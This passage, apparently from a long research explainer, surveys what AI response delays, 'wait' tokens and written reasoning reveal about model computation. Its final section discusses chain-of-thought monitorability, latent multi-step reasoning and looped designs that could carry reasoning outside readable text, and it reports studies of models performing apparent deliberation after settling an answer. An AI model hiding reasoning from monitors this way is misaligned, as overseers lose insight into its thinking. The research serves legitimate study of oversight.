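delay = queueing + reading the prompt + tool calls + (hidden reasoning tokens ÷ writing speed).

The visible reply then takes its own length divided by the writing speed.

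Part of a pause can be time spent queueing behind other people's requests. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Until October 2026, a slow response from one model's provider could hold up every other visitor's request. To save money, the site also sometimes replayed a stored answer to a repeated question. Replays took a median of 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for fresh answers to the same set of prompts, so a very quick reply may involve no new computation by the model.

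A model reads a prompt quickly because it can process many of the prompt's tokens at the same time. This step adds almost no delay for a one-line question but can add seconds for a long report.

Hidden reasoning delays an answer because the model writes its tokens one after another. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that response time was almost proportional to the number of tokens, and that switching reasoning on raised the count from several dozen to a few thousand. How much a model writes also depends on an effort setting that the user may never see. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimated that, in one set-up, moving OpenAI's older GPT-5 from minimal to low effort multiplied the cost of its reasoning by nearly 30, and moving it to medium by more than 100. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) warns that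 the computation triggered by such settings is not fully comparable between companies.

During a tool call, the model waits while other software searches the web or runs a program. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* gave models a procedure that looked up documents in several steps, and the average response time rose from 54 to 324 seconds. Some of the increase came from the models writing more.

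A model's writing speed varies with its size, the hardware and the number of users sharing a machine. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* timed Google models that assessed home videos of children. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 61 seconds per video and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash took 56, although Flash wrote more hidden reasoning.

The nine-second silence from the start of this report could have any of these causes. Each row below adds up to nine seconds, with invented but plausible figures:

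| Main cause | Queue | Reading the prompt | Tool calls | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | 0.3 s | 0.2 s | none | 680 tokens at 80 a second: 8.5 s |
| Busy server | 7.0 s | 0.2 s | none | 144 tokens at 80 a second: 1.8 s |
| Long document | 0.3 s | 5.0 s | none | 296 tokens at 80 a second: 3.7 s |
| Web search | 0.3 s | 0.2 s | 6.0 s | 200 tokens at 80 a second: 2.5 s |
| Slow hardware | 0.3 s | 0.2 s | none | 340 tokens at 40 a second: 8.5 s |

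The amount of reasoning differs almost fivefold between the top two rows. The user can rule out some rows, since they know whether they attached a long document, and many products show when they are searching. Repeating the question also helps, because queueing can only add time. The fastest of twenty attempts is therefore closer to the model's own working time than the average is, as long as none of them returned a stored answer. If the visible text arrives as fast as the model writes it, the user can also estimate the most hidden text the model could have written in the nine seconds. They can't estimate the least, because the model may have spent most of that time waiting.

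Comparisons between models have the same problem. *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* measured average times from 2.1 seconds for GPT-4o-mini to 16.6 seconds for GPT-5. Across eight models, the slower ones tended to score higher, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers put back Grok 4, which they had left out because its requests sometimes took very long to route.

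### Why a hard word takes no longer than an easy one

A person may stop mid-sentence to work something out, but the design of most language models doesn't allow this. A standard transformer, the type of network behind nearly all of them, sends every token through the same layers in the same order, and each weight in use contributes about one multiplication and one addition. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them per token. Each token therefore takes roughly 74 billion operations, whether it is "the" or the last digit of a long multiplication. Processing the earlier text as context takes additional operations, but their number grows with the length of the text and doesn't depend on how hard the next word is.

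A standard model has to write more tokens to put more computation into a problem, so researchers use the length of its written reasoning as a proxy for thinking time.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up writing, makes the pace of the text uneven. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, and supplies the next token itself. Suppose the draft has four tokens and the large model accepts each with probability α, independently of the others. One pass then yields on average

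(1 − α⁵) / (1 − α)

tokens, which is 4.1 when α is 0.9 and 1.9 when α is 0.5. Text that the small model guesses well appears about twice as fast. Someone timing the words would learn which passages were predictable to the small model, and a predictable sentence can still state the result of a difficult calculation.

Pauses are even harder to interpret in looped models, which send a token through the same layers several times before writing anything. In some of these models, the number of passes can vary from token to token, so a pause could reflect extra computation on one word without any written reasoning.

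### Reasoning length as a measure of difficulty

Andrea de Varda and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave people and reasoning models the same problems in seven kinds of task. These ranged in difficulty from arithmetic to puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The researchers timed the people but counted tokens for the models because, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on its effort. The models used more tokens on problems that took people longer. Davidson gives the correlations as 0.34 to 0.89, depending on the task. Squaring these shows that reasoning length accounted for 12% to 79% of the variation in human times.

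Some of that agreement can be trivial, because a longer question takes people longer to read and may also give a model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between item length and human response time, so it removed the effect of length before comparing people with models.

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected that nobody had shown that the extra tokens had any effect. When they made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reason for longer, for less time, or not at all on six of the seven tasks, accuracy hardly changed on five of them. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, which people find harder. Vankov and colleagues suspect that models learned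 to write more on harder problems simply because their training examples paired harder problems with longer solutions.

This is a strong objection to calling the extra tokens necessary. It is a weaker objection to the idea that length indicates difficulty, because a habit of writing more about hard problems would be informative however the model acquired it. But the habit might not carry over to unfamiliar problems.

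Davidson tested this on a task without correct answers. He asked 1,854 people and six models which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Some pairs were harder because both posts contained the same slur, so the choice depended on other details. People took 31% longer over these pairs, and the models' reasoning grew by between 51% and 306%. When Davidson averaged over pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation between human time and reasoning length was 0.85 to 0.93. For single decisions, which are what someone watching one reply sees, the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19, so reasoning length accounted for less than 4% of the variation in human time.

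The link between a problem's difficulty and the length of a model's reasoning can disappear on problems further from the training data. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, together with the steps that a standard search procedure, A*, takes to solve each one. The number of steps gave them an exact measure of difficulty. The model solved 80% of new mazes from the same generator, and the length of its reasoning roughly followed the number of steps needed. On mazes from a different generator, that relationship vanished. On grids with no walls, which should be the easiest case, the model solved 5 out of 100 and sometimes wrote until it hit its limit of about 32,000 tokens.

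Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a model's reasoning reflects how far a problem is from the training data more than how hard it is. Their model was tiny by current standards and learned only by imitation, with no reinforcement learning, so the result may not transfer to leading models. But it does show that reasoning length can track difficulty on every familiar problem and fail to do so on an unfamiliar one.

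Donders's subtraction works no better with tokens. In a study described in The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, researchers joined pairs of mathematics problems into single questions. If the steps added up, the reasoning for a joint question would be about as long as the reasoning for its two parts combined. All ten models failed this test, although most wrote more on harder problems.

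### What a long chain of thought says about the answer

For some models, a long deliberation is a sign that the answer may be wrong, although people often treat it as a good sign.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected 450 answers to competition mathematics problems from each of four models and sorted them by length into ten equal groups.

| Model | Accuracy in the best group | Accuracy in the longest group |
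|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 91% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 100% | 84% |

Each group has 45 answers, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the drops for DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, are far too large for that. QwQ and Qwen3 write at length about almost everything, so an unusually long chain of thought from them is only a weak warning.

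Much of the writing is also unnecessary for reaching the answer. Zhai and colleagues took correct solutions, cut them off after each step and forced the model to answer at once. Across the four models and two sets of problems, 61% to 93% of the steps were unnecessary, and the first step was often enough. But harder problems required more steps. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps on the easiest competition problems and 19 on the hardest. Length is therefore some evidence of difficulty, though much of it is padding. Zhai and colleagues attribute the padding to training that rewards correct answers and does not penalize length.

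The table has a weakness, because hard problems cause both long reasoning and wrong answers. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) dealt with this by comparing successes and failures on the same problem, using data that de Varda's group had released. On the coloured-grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models reasoned longer when they failed. This is partly because some people gave up. Among failed human attempts, the quickest quarter involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter.

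Wang found the same contrast between people and models in a test of intuitive reasoning, though the human result was weak. In a third task, about relations between things, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, and the contrast appeared only in a joint analysis. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task, so it provides little evidence either way.

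A more serious limit is that each model tried each problem only once, so the comparison on a given puzzle is between one model that failed at length and another that succeeded briefly. It doesn't show that any particular model is more likely to be wrong when it writes more than usual on the same question. Anyone who can run a model repeatedly could check this, but would need to check each model separately. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* timed answers to questions about oral surgery. OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 when it was wrong, while GPT-4o, which does not write out reasoning first, took 0.2 seconds either way.

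The length of a model's reasoning also doesn't show whether it is doing more of the same thing or something different. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) recorded activations while models reasoned, treated the sequence as a path, and measured how directly it led from start to end. They corrected for length because longer paths are automatically less direct. After this correction, reasoning models took more direct paths on harder programming problems, with a median correlation of 0.41, while otherwise similar models without reasoning training showed almost no such pattern. On logic puzzles, both kinds of model showed it. A token count would not have revealed these changes in directness on either task.

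### How people interpret the wait

Users don't see token counts and mostly judge by what appears on the screen. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026), which displayed a chatbot's "thinking" before its replies, commonly took the time spent as a sign of effort. Some who used an emotionally supportive chatbot felt it was pausing to understand them.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested how far the delay alone can create such impressions. At New York University, they randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply began. Everyone used GPT-4o, and after the wait the text always appeared at 25 tokens a second. Half of the participants did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the rest did advisory ones, such as commenting on a friend's plan to change career. The model wrote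 new replies for each person, so the wording varied, but the length of the wait was unrelated to how the model produced them.

People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. Usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9. The delay made no significant difference to ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding or trustworthiness, or to whether the replies met expectations. It also didn't change how many prompts people wrote.

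These effects are small. The delay explained about 4% of the variation in thoughtfulness ratings. Tan and colleagues also tested seven ratings, which made a chance finding more likely. After a strict correction for this, the result for thoughtfulness would be only just significant, and the result for usefulness would no longer be significant. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, the university's own account, warns that people may place undue trust in slower systems. The trust ratings in this experiment do not support that worry, though it is a reasonable one.

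Everyday use provides even less evidence that people rate an answer more highly when they have to wait for it. In the 324,029 compar:IA conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, answers slowed by congestion did no better in visitors' votes, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. The votes depended instead on whether visitors saw the text being written. The same stored answer won 57% of its decisive votes when it had appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared almost at once. Visitors were also more likely to call it incorrect when it appeared almost at once.

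In the NYU experiment, 140 people noticed a delay and described what they made of it. The most common response, from 63 of them, was that it made little or no difference. Another 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and some of them expected a better answer. About 14% suspected a technical problem, such as a poor connection. During the wait, the researchers' server was holding back text that GPT-4o had already started to write.

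## Words of hesitation in written reasoning

### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

A hesitation marker is a word such as "wait" or "hmm" that seems to signal doubt or reconsideration. A person who says "wait" in the middle of a calculation has usually noticed something. In January 2025 a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek encouraged people to interpret a model's "wait" the same way.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning after pretraining, without first giving it examples of good reasoning. The reward depended only on a correct final answer and a simple layout, not on the reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning grew much longer.

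Partway through training, the model was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After squaring both sides twice, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became far more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek saw this as a sign that the model had developed new reasoning strategies by itself. But DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200. Longer responses have room for more of every word, which may explain part of the rise.

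*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found the word in the pretrained model from which R1-Zero started. When given 500 mathematics problems, that model already wrote "Aha" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" in its answers. R1-Zero reflected more often, but more reflection did not necessarily come with higher accuracy. The behaviour can also appear without the word. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's training in which the model learned to correct itself in complex ways but did not adopt the human-sounding tone. In the finished DeepSeek-R1, however, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that phrases beginning with "wait" or "alternatively" often mark the places where the model reconsiders.

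### Where the word comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (October 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They had 120 models solve mathematics problems and counted how often each wrote the word per 1,000 tokens. They did the same for earlier checkpoints where developers had published them. They treated the word as absent if it appeared less than once in 20,000 tokens (0.05 per 1,000).

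Their main evidence is a set of 18 training runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 runs the trained model still hardly ever wrote the word. The table gives three of these runs, including the exception, and three cases with a different history.

| Model and training | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before and after |
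|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, reinforcement learning | 10.8%, 91.4% | 0, below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning | 16.9%, 76.0% | below 0.01, 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning (the exception) | 71.2%, 79.0% | below 0.01, 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 35.8%, 89.5% | below 0.01, 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.1%, 35.7% | 0.04, 4.03 |
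| OLMo-3 7B, reinforcement learning | 52.3%, 84.9% | 5.07, 12.68 |

The gain in the first row is partly an artefact, because the untrained model scored badly with the test's prompt format. Even so, these models became much better at mathematics without the word. They didn't switch to "hmm" or "hold on" either. In Kou and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math, nearly every such sentence opener was "however".

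The exception's developers had raised the share of reasoning and synthetic text late in pretraining, and Kou and colleagues suspect that "wait" was already latent in the model, although they could not check. The same training recipe on a larger model from the same family left the rate at 0.04, just under the threshold.

The clearest evidence of when a model starts to write "wait" comes from OLMo-3, because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. After ordinary pretraining it wrote the word 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. Mid-training, a later stage of pretraining on more carefully selected text, raised the rate to 4.03. The text for that stage included written reasoning from other models. Fine-tuning on such reasoning has the same effect. Of 14 models that did not use the word before this fine-tuning, 13 used it afterwards, and the other began its sentences with "but"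 and "perhaps" instead.

Reinforcement learning can make a model that already writes "Wait" use it more often, about as often, or not at all. OLMo-3's rate peaked at 17 per 1,000 tokens during one reinforcement learning run, but a different recipe applied to the same starting model produced no increase. Kou and colleagues taught a small model the word by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions with sentences that opened with "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model didn't write it once in more than 3 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The training had also shortened the model's answers, but a repeat with a higher length limit removed the word just as thoroughly.

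R1-Zero fits this pattern, because its starting model already wrote "wait" and reinforcement learning made the word more common. A sudden rise in "wait" is therefore poor evidence that a model has just learned to reconsider. All the reinforcement-learning runs in the study used English-language mathematics and models with at most 32 billion weights, so much larger runs could behave differently. Except in the planting experiment, the study also compares models that differ in more than one respect.

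### Does "wait" follow a mistake?

A word learned from others can still carry information, just as people who learned "ouch" from their parents mostly say it when something hurts. Kou and colleagues tested what "wait" signals by writing the opening steps of a solution in two versions, one correct and one with a single arithmetic error. They had the model continue each version and recorded whether a hesitation marker appeared within two sentences.

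The hit rate is the share of continuations with a marker when there was an error, and the false-alarm rate is the share when there was none. Two measures from the psychology of perception combine them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means markers better distinguish errors from correct steps. A lower c means the model writes markers more readily, whether or not anything is wrong.

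The probability that a particular "wait" follows an error depends on how common errors are, as well as on the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the hit rate is 60%, the false-alarm rate is 20% and 10% of steps contain an error. Among 1,000 steps, a marker follows 60 of the 100 with errors and 180 of the 900 without. Only 60 of the 240 markers, or 25%, follow an error.

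The next table shows this example alongside the study's figures for the word "wait" in OLMo-3. Every figure in the last column assumes that 10% of steps contain an error.

| Case | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Chance that a "wait" follows an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 | 25% |
| OLMo-3 before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 | 21% |
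| OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 | 24% |

Training strengthened the link between markers and errors, as the rise in d′ shows, although Kou and colleagues had predicted that it would weaken it. The model also became more likely to write "wait" after correct steps, and the two changes nearly cancel in the last column. The absence of a "wait" became more informative, lowering the chance of an error from 10% to about 4%, compared with about 7% before the training. If half of all steps contained an error, as might happen on harder material, a "wait" from the trained model would follow an error 74% of the time.

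The typical use of "wait" also changed. In solutions of broadly similar length to the same problem, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" 10 times at the first of three checkpoints, 16 at the second and 36 at the last. The earliest solution contained "Wait, is that correct?" and the latest contained "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which only restates a correct value.

The test used only arithmetical errors that the researchers wrote themselves. A model may find its own mistakes harder to notice, in which case the real hit rate would be lower.

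A second model used to count genuine revisions in the reasoning can disagree with experts about whether they became more common. Kou and colleagues checked two such judges against experts who had labelled 60 sentences without knowing which checkpoint each came from. By the experts' labels, the estimated share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over the training. One judge's labels showed a similar rise, but the other's showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%.

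### Is the model still deciding?

A model may have settled on its answer long before it writes "wait", even if the word sometimes follows a mistake. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (June 2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues looked for the point at which three open models settle on an answer. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence, much as Zhai and colleagues did with steps, then forced the model to answer and recorded how confident it was.

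Each sentence's contribution is the confidence after it minus the confidence before it. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest contribution was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually took the model from no firm answer to its final one. Scalena and colleagues call that sentence the commitment boundary. Google's gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The text after the boundary was still full of hedging and rechecking.

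They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. The model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven because in the first case they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model could not recover the answer from later text. When they changed half of the later numbers, the model kept its answer in only 72% of runs. The later text therefore has some influence, though perhaps only because it repeats the answer.

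The boundary also makes late hesitation look more futile than it is. It marks where the model moves to its final answer, so a "wait" that overturns an earlier answer will almost always come before it. The checks after it are mostly those that found nothing to change, but they are still checks, just as reading through a letter and finding no mistakes is still proofreading. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling the later text useless, since they measured only its effect on a forced answer.

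They found real changes of mind before the boundary. In a good proportion of its solutions, gpt-oss-20b was at some point confident of a different answer and later dropped it. These solutions were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, had made a similar distinction in January. They tracked the probability of the correct answer through a chain of thought and found that it tends to jump suddenly. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". A rethink typically leads to an alternative ("Wait, but in this case"), while a recall introduces a check of something already settled ("Wait, but let me double-check"). A reader cannot tell the two apart from the word alone, or reliably from the words that follow.

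The same word can also be a better sign of progress in one model than in a closely related one. Hwang and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had learned from about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, which started from the same pretrained model but had learned from about 1,000. The model with less training wrote about one and a half times as many rethinks, but a rethink in the other was about four times as likely to precede a large jump in the probability of the right answer. Hwang and colleagues suggest that s1.1-32B had learned to write "wait" without learning when it helps.

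Models can sometimes correct mistakes that their usual late checks miss. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning into 17 types, mostly with an automatic labeller that they had tuned to agree with experts. The double-checks that models made after reaching an answer were mainly shallow and rarely led to a substantial revision. But when the researchers explicitly prompted a richer kind of reflection in 62 cases where self-correction had failed, the models got 43 of them right.

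### Taking the word out and putting it in

Experiments that suppress words of hesitation give conflicting results about whether the words affect a model's performance. Hwang and colleagues suppressed a group of words that were more common in wrong solutions, including "wait" and "alternatively". Average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B, but rose slightly for s1.1-32B, from 70.2% to 71.2%. Kou and colleagues describe the same disagreement in earlier work, where one group found that suppressing such words harmed accuracy and another found that it did little harm to models trained by reinforcement learning.

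A model can reconsider without using words of hesitation. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compared asking models to avoid hesitation markers with banning the tokens, partly to see whether reflection would continue without them. Kou and colleagues summarise its view as that the markers are surface cues and that suppressing them need not remove the reflection. A ban can also remove words that don't signal hesitation. The study's list includes "we", "let" and "like" as well as "wait", "hmm" and "oops", so a fall in accuracy might have nothing to do with hesitation.

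Kou and colleagues tested the effect of adding words of hesitation by inserting "Wait," after correct steps in OLMo-3's reasoning. According to an automatic judge, the model after reinforcement learning then revised the step in 20.8% of cases. The rate was 21.3% after "Hold on," and 5.5% after a neutral "Next,". These figures suggest that such words can cause reconsideration as well as reflect it. But Kou and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive, because the judge agreed poorly with human experts on this task and a second automatic measure proved unreliable.

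Some software inserts "wait" into a model's reasoning to make it reason for longer, so a "wait" in the text may not have been generated by the model. The developers of s1.1-32B introduced this technique, which they call budget forcing.

### Evidence of real changes of belief

The best evidence that hesitation can be genuine comes from comparing the text with the model's activations. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes, which are small classifiers that read one property from activations, to estimate which answer a model favoured at each point in its reasoning. Another model marked the steps that contained backtracking, reconsideration or a stated realisation.

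In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence from the first step, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. In another example, about the Python programming language, the model first leaned towards an answer that was right for an older version. It then wrote about the difference between versions, and the answer the probe read from the activations changed at about the same time.

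To see which case is more typical, Boppana and colleagues examined 522 of DeepSeek-R1's answers to general-knowledge questions. In 215 of them, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Those answers contained 0.020 changes of direction per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. The researchers conclude that such changes are genuine when they appear, and that they occur "almost exclusively" in answers with large shifts of belief.

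Their figures support a weaker claim. Apparent changes of direction were about half as common when the model was confident throughout, but they were far from exclusive to answers in which it wavered. If both groups of answers had the same number of steps, about a quarter of all such changes would have come from the confident answers, or less if those answers were shorter.

The link is also weaker for single moments than for whole answers. On the general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's estimate as at other times. This pattern disappeared on harder science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, the words seemed to come before the shift instead. The results also changed substantially with the number of steps the researchers counted as "near" a shift. Frequent hesitation therefore suggests that the model was unsure at some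 point in the answer, but does not show where.

In an earlier study, *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked at what happens inside a small reasoning model just before it writes "wait". They broke the model's activations into 32,768 recurring patterns, called features, and picked out the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" as the next token and the 50 that most lowered it. The features that raised it were mostly active where the model was backtracking, while those that lowered it appeared in more varied places, including where the model was restarting or wrapping up.

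They then strengthened individual features while the model looked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. One feature sent the model back to its initial approach, and another made it write "I don't know" over and over. The model's state before a "wait" can therefore affect the reasoning that follows. But strengthening many of the features that promote "wait" just produced "wait wait wait", and Troitskii and colleagues suspect that these features do little except produce the word. These examples come from one problem and one model with 8 billion weights. In a test on 100 problems, strengthening three of the features left accuracy close to its original 81%, while strengthening a fourth lowered it to 61%.

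These findings conflict less than they first appear to. The evidence that words of hesitation are decorative comes mainly from easy questions and from late in the reasoning, when the answer is often already settled. The evidence that they mark real reconsideration comes mainly from before the answer settles, and many models use the same word in both cases.

### What a marker is worth

If a model has been tested, dividing a marker's hit rate by its false-alarm rate gives the factor by which the marker multiplies the odds of a recent error. For "wait" in OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning, the factor is 73.7 / 25.4, or about 2.9. Kou and colleagues also report d′ and c for hesitation markers of all kinds, at the start and end of three OLMo training runs. Their values imply factors between about 1.6 and 2.1. If one step in ten contains an error, a hesitation marker then raises the probability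 of a recent error from 10% to between 15% and 19%. This helps in deciding which passages to check first, but it is far from proof of an error.

The factor holds only for the checkpoint and the kind of problem tested. An observer cannot apply it again for every repetition, because the words in "wait, wait, wait" are not independent pieces of evidence. Measuring it also requires writing part of the model's reasoning and letting the model continue, which users cannot do if the service hides that reasoning.

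With an unknown model, the observer does not know how often it normally writes "wait". Kou and colleagues measured rates from zero to more than 12 per 1,000 tokens among models that solve most of the same problems. A model that never writes the word may still be correcting itself, so an observer can infer nothing from the word's absence. Frequent use is reasonable evidence that the model's training text included written reasoning containing the word, but much weaker evidence about the problem at hand.

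The user who saw "wait" after nine seconds does not know the model's hit rate or false-alarm rate, so the word should barely change their estimate of whether the assistant caught a mistake.

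## Reasoning that is never written down

Some of the reasoning behind the nine-second reply may never have been written down, even in hidden text. A language model can take several steps towards an answer before it writes its next token, and the strongest models can now solve fairly hard problems this way.

### Several steps inside one token

A transformer's layers run one after another, so each layer can use the results of earlier layers. Suppose a prompt states that Ann's teacher is Bob, Bob's neighbour is Cy and Cy's employer is Dee, then asks who employs the neighbour of Ann's teacher. One layer can find Bob, a later layer can use Bob to find Cy, and a layer after that can use Cy to find Dee. The model can then answer "Dee" without first writing "Bob" or "Cy".

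The number of layers limits how long such a sequence can be. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, performs about 400 operations in sequence for each token. A longer prompt doesn't lengthen the sequence, because each layer of a standard transformer can use only what lower layers computed, for earlier tokens as well as the current one.

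A model can still do a lot within that limit because it processes all the tokens in a prompt in parallel. Suppose a prompt contains a list of every employee's boss, with bosses listed before their staff, and a question about who is eight levels above Zoe. Following the chain one boss at a time takes eight lookups in a row. But if the model looks up the entry for every employee's boss at the same time, one round finds who is two levels above each employee. In the second round, it looks up the result for that higher person, which gives the person four levels up. A third round reaches eight levels, and ten rounds would reach 1,024.

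Some calculations have no known shortcut like this. If a program scrambles a number a thousand times, using each result as the next input, the only known way to get the answer may be to do all thousand steps in order.

A model can exceed this limit by writing, because each token that comes out of the top layer goes back in at the bottom. If one token allows 400 operations in sequence, 250 tokens allow up to 100,000. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, therefore argues that any long enough sequence of reasoning in a standard transformer must pass through the written text, which serves as the model's memory for intermediate results.

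A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17, bits of information, while the activations at a single layer consist of thousands of numbers. To build further on a result from its top layers, a model has to encode that result in the text, though perhaps not in a form that a person would recognise.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, passes each token through the same layers more than once, which adds computation steps without adding text. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. The second pass adds no weights to store but nearly doubles the computation.

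Developers could in principle add many more passes, though it is unclear whether this would be worthwhile. According to the LessWrong essay, Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion weights, could use 64 passes, while Loopie, with 20 billion weights, uses two. (The essay took the figure for Loopie from an AI-written summary of the literature.) Nanbeige's developers found that going beyond two passes brought hardly any benefit and made training much slower.

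Some looped designs might avoid the depth limit. A model stores some of each layer's activations so that it can use them when processing later tokens. In a standard transformer, a low layer can read only what the same layer stored for earlier tokens. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that in some looped designs, an early pass over a new token can read what a late pass stored for an earlier token. The results of a late pass could then feed into an early one without being written as words. The model would still have to write tokens to gain more steps, but those tokens could be meaningless. A limit of three passes per token would therefore not limit the length of the unwritten reasoning over a whole reply.

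### Measuring the ability

The no-CoT (chain of thought) time horizon measures how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. It is the time people take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time when it has to answer immediately. "Think Fast", a June 2026 paper, assembled tasks for measuring it, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on 37 sets of them. In 31 sets, the answer is a single token, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. The other six require longer answers, such as a program.

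Each problem has an estimate of how long a person would need. The researchers correct for lucky guesses, so that a score of 25% on a test with four options counts as zero, and they give every set of tasks equal weight. They then fit a curve to the results. One way to write its formula is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The time horizon is h, because P is one half when t equals h. The number s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The preferred fit for Astra's single-token answers has h = 18.7 minutes and s = 0.554. This curve predicts success on 84% of one-minute tasks and 22% of three-hour tasks.

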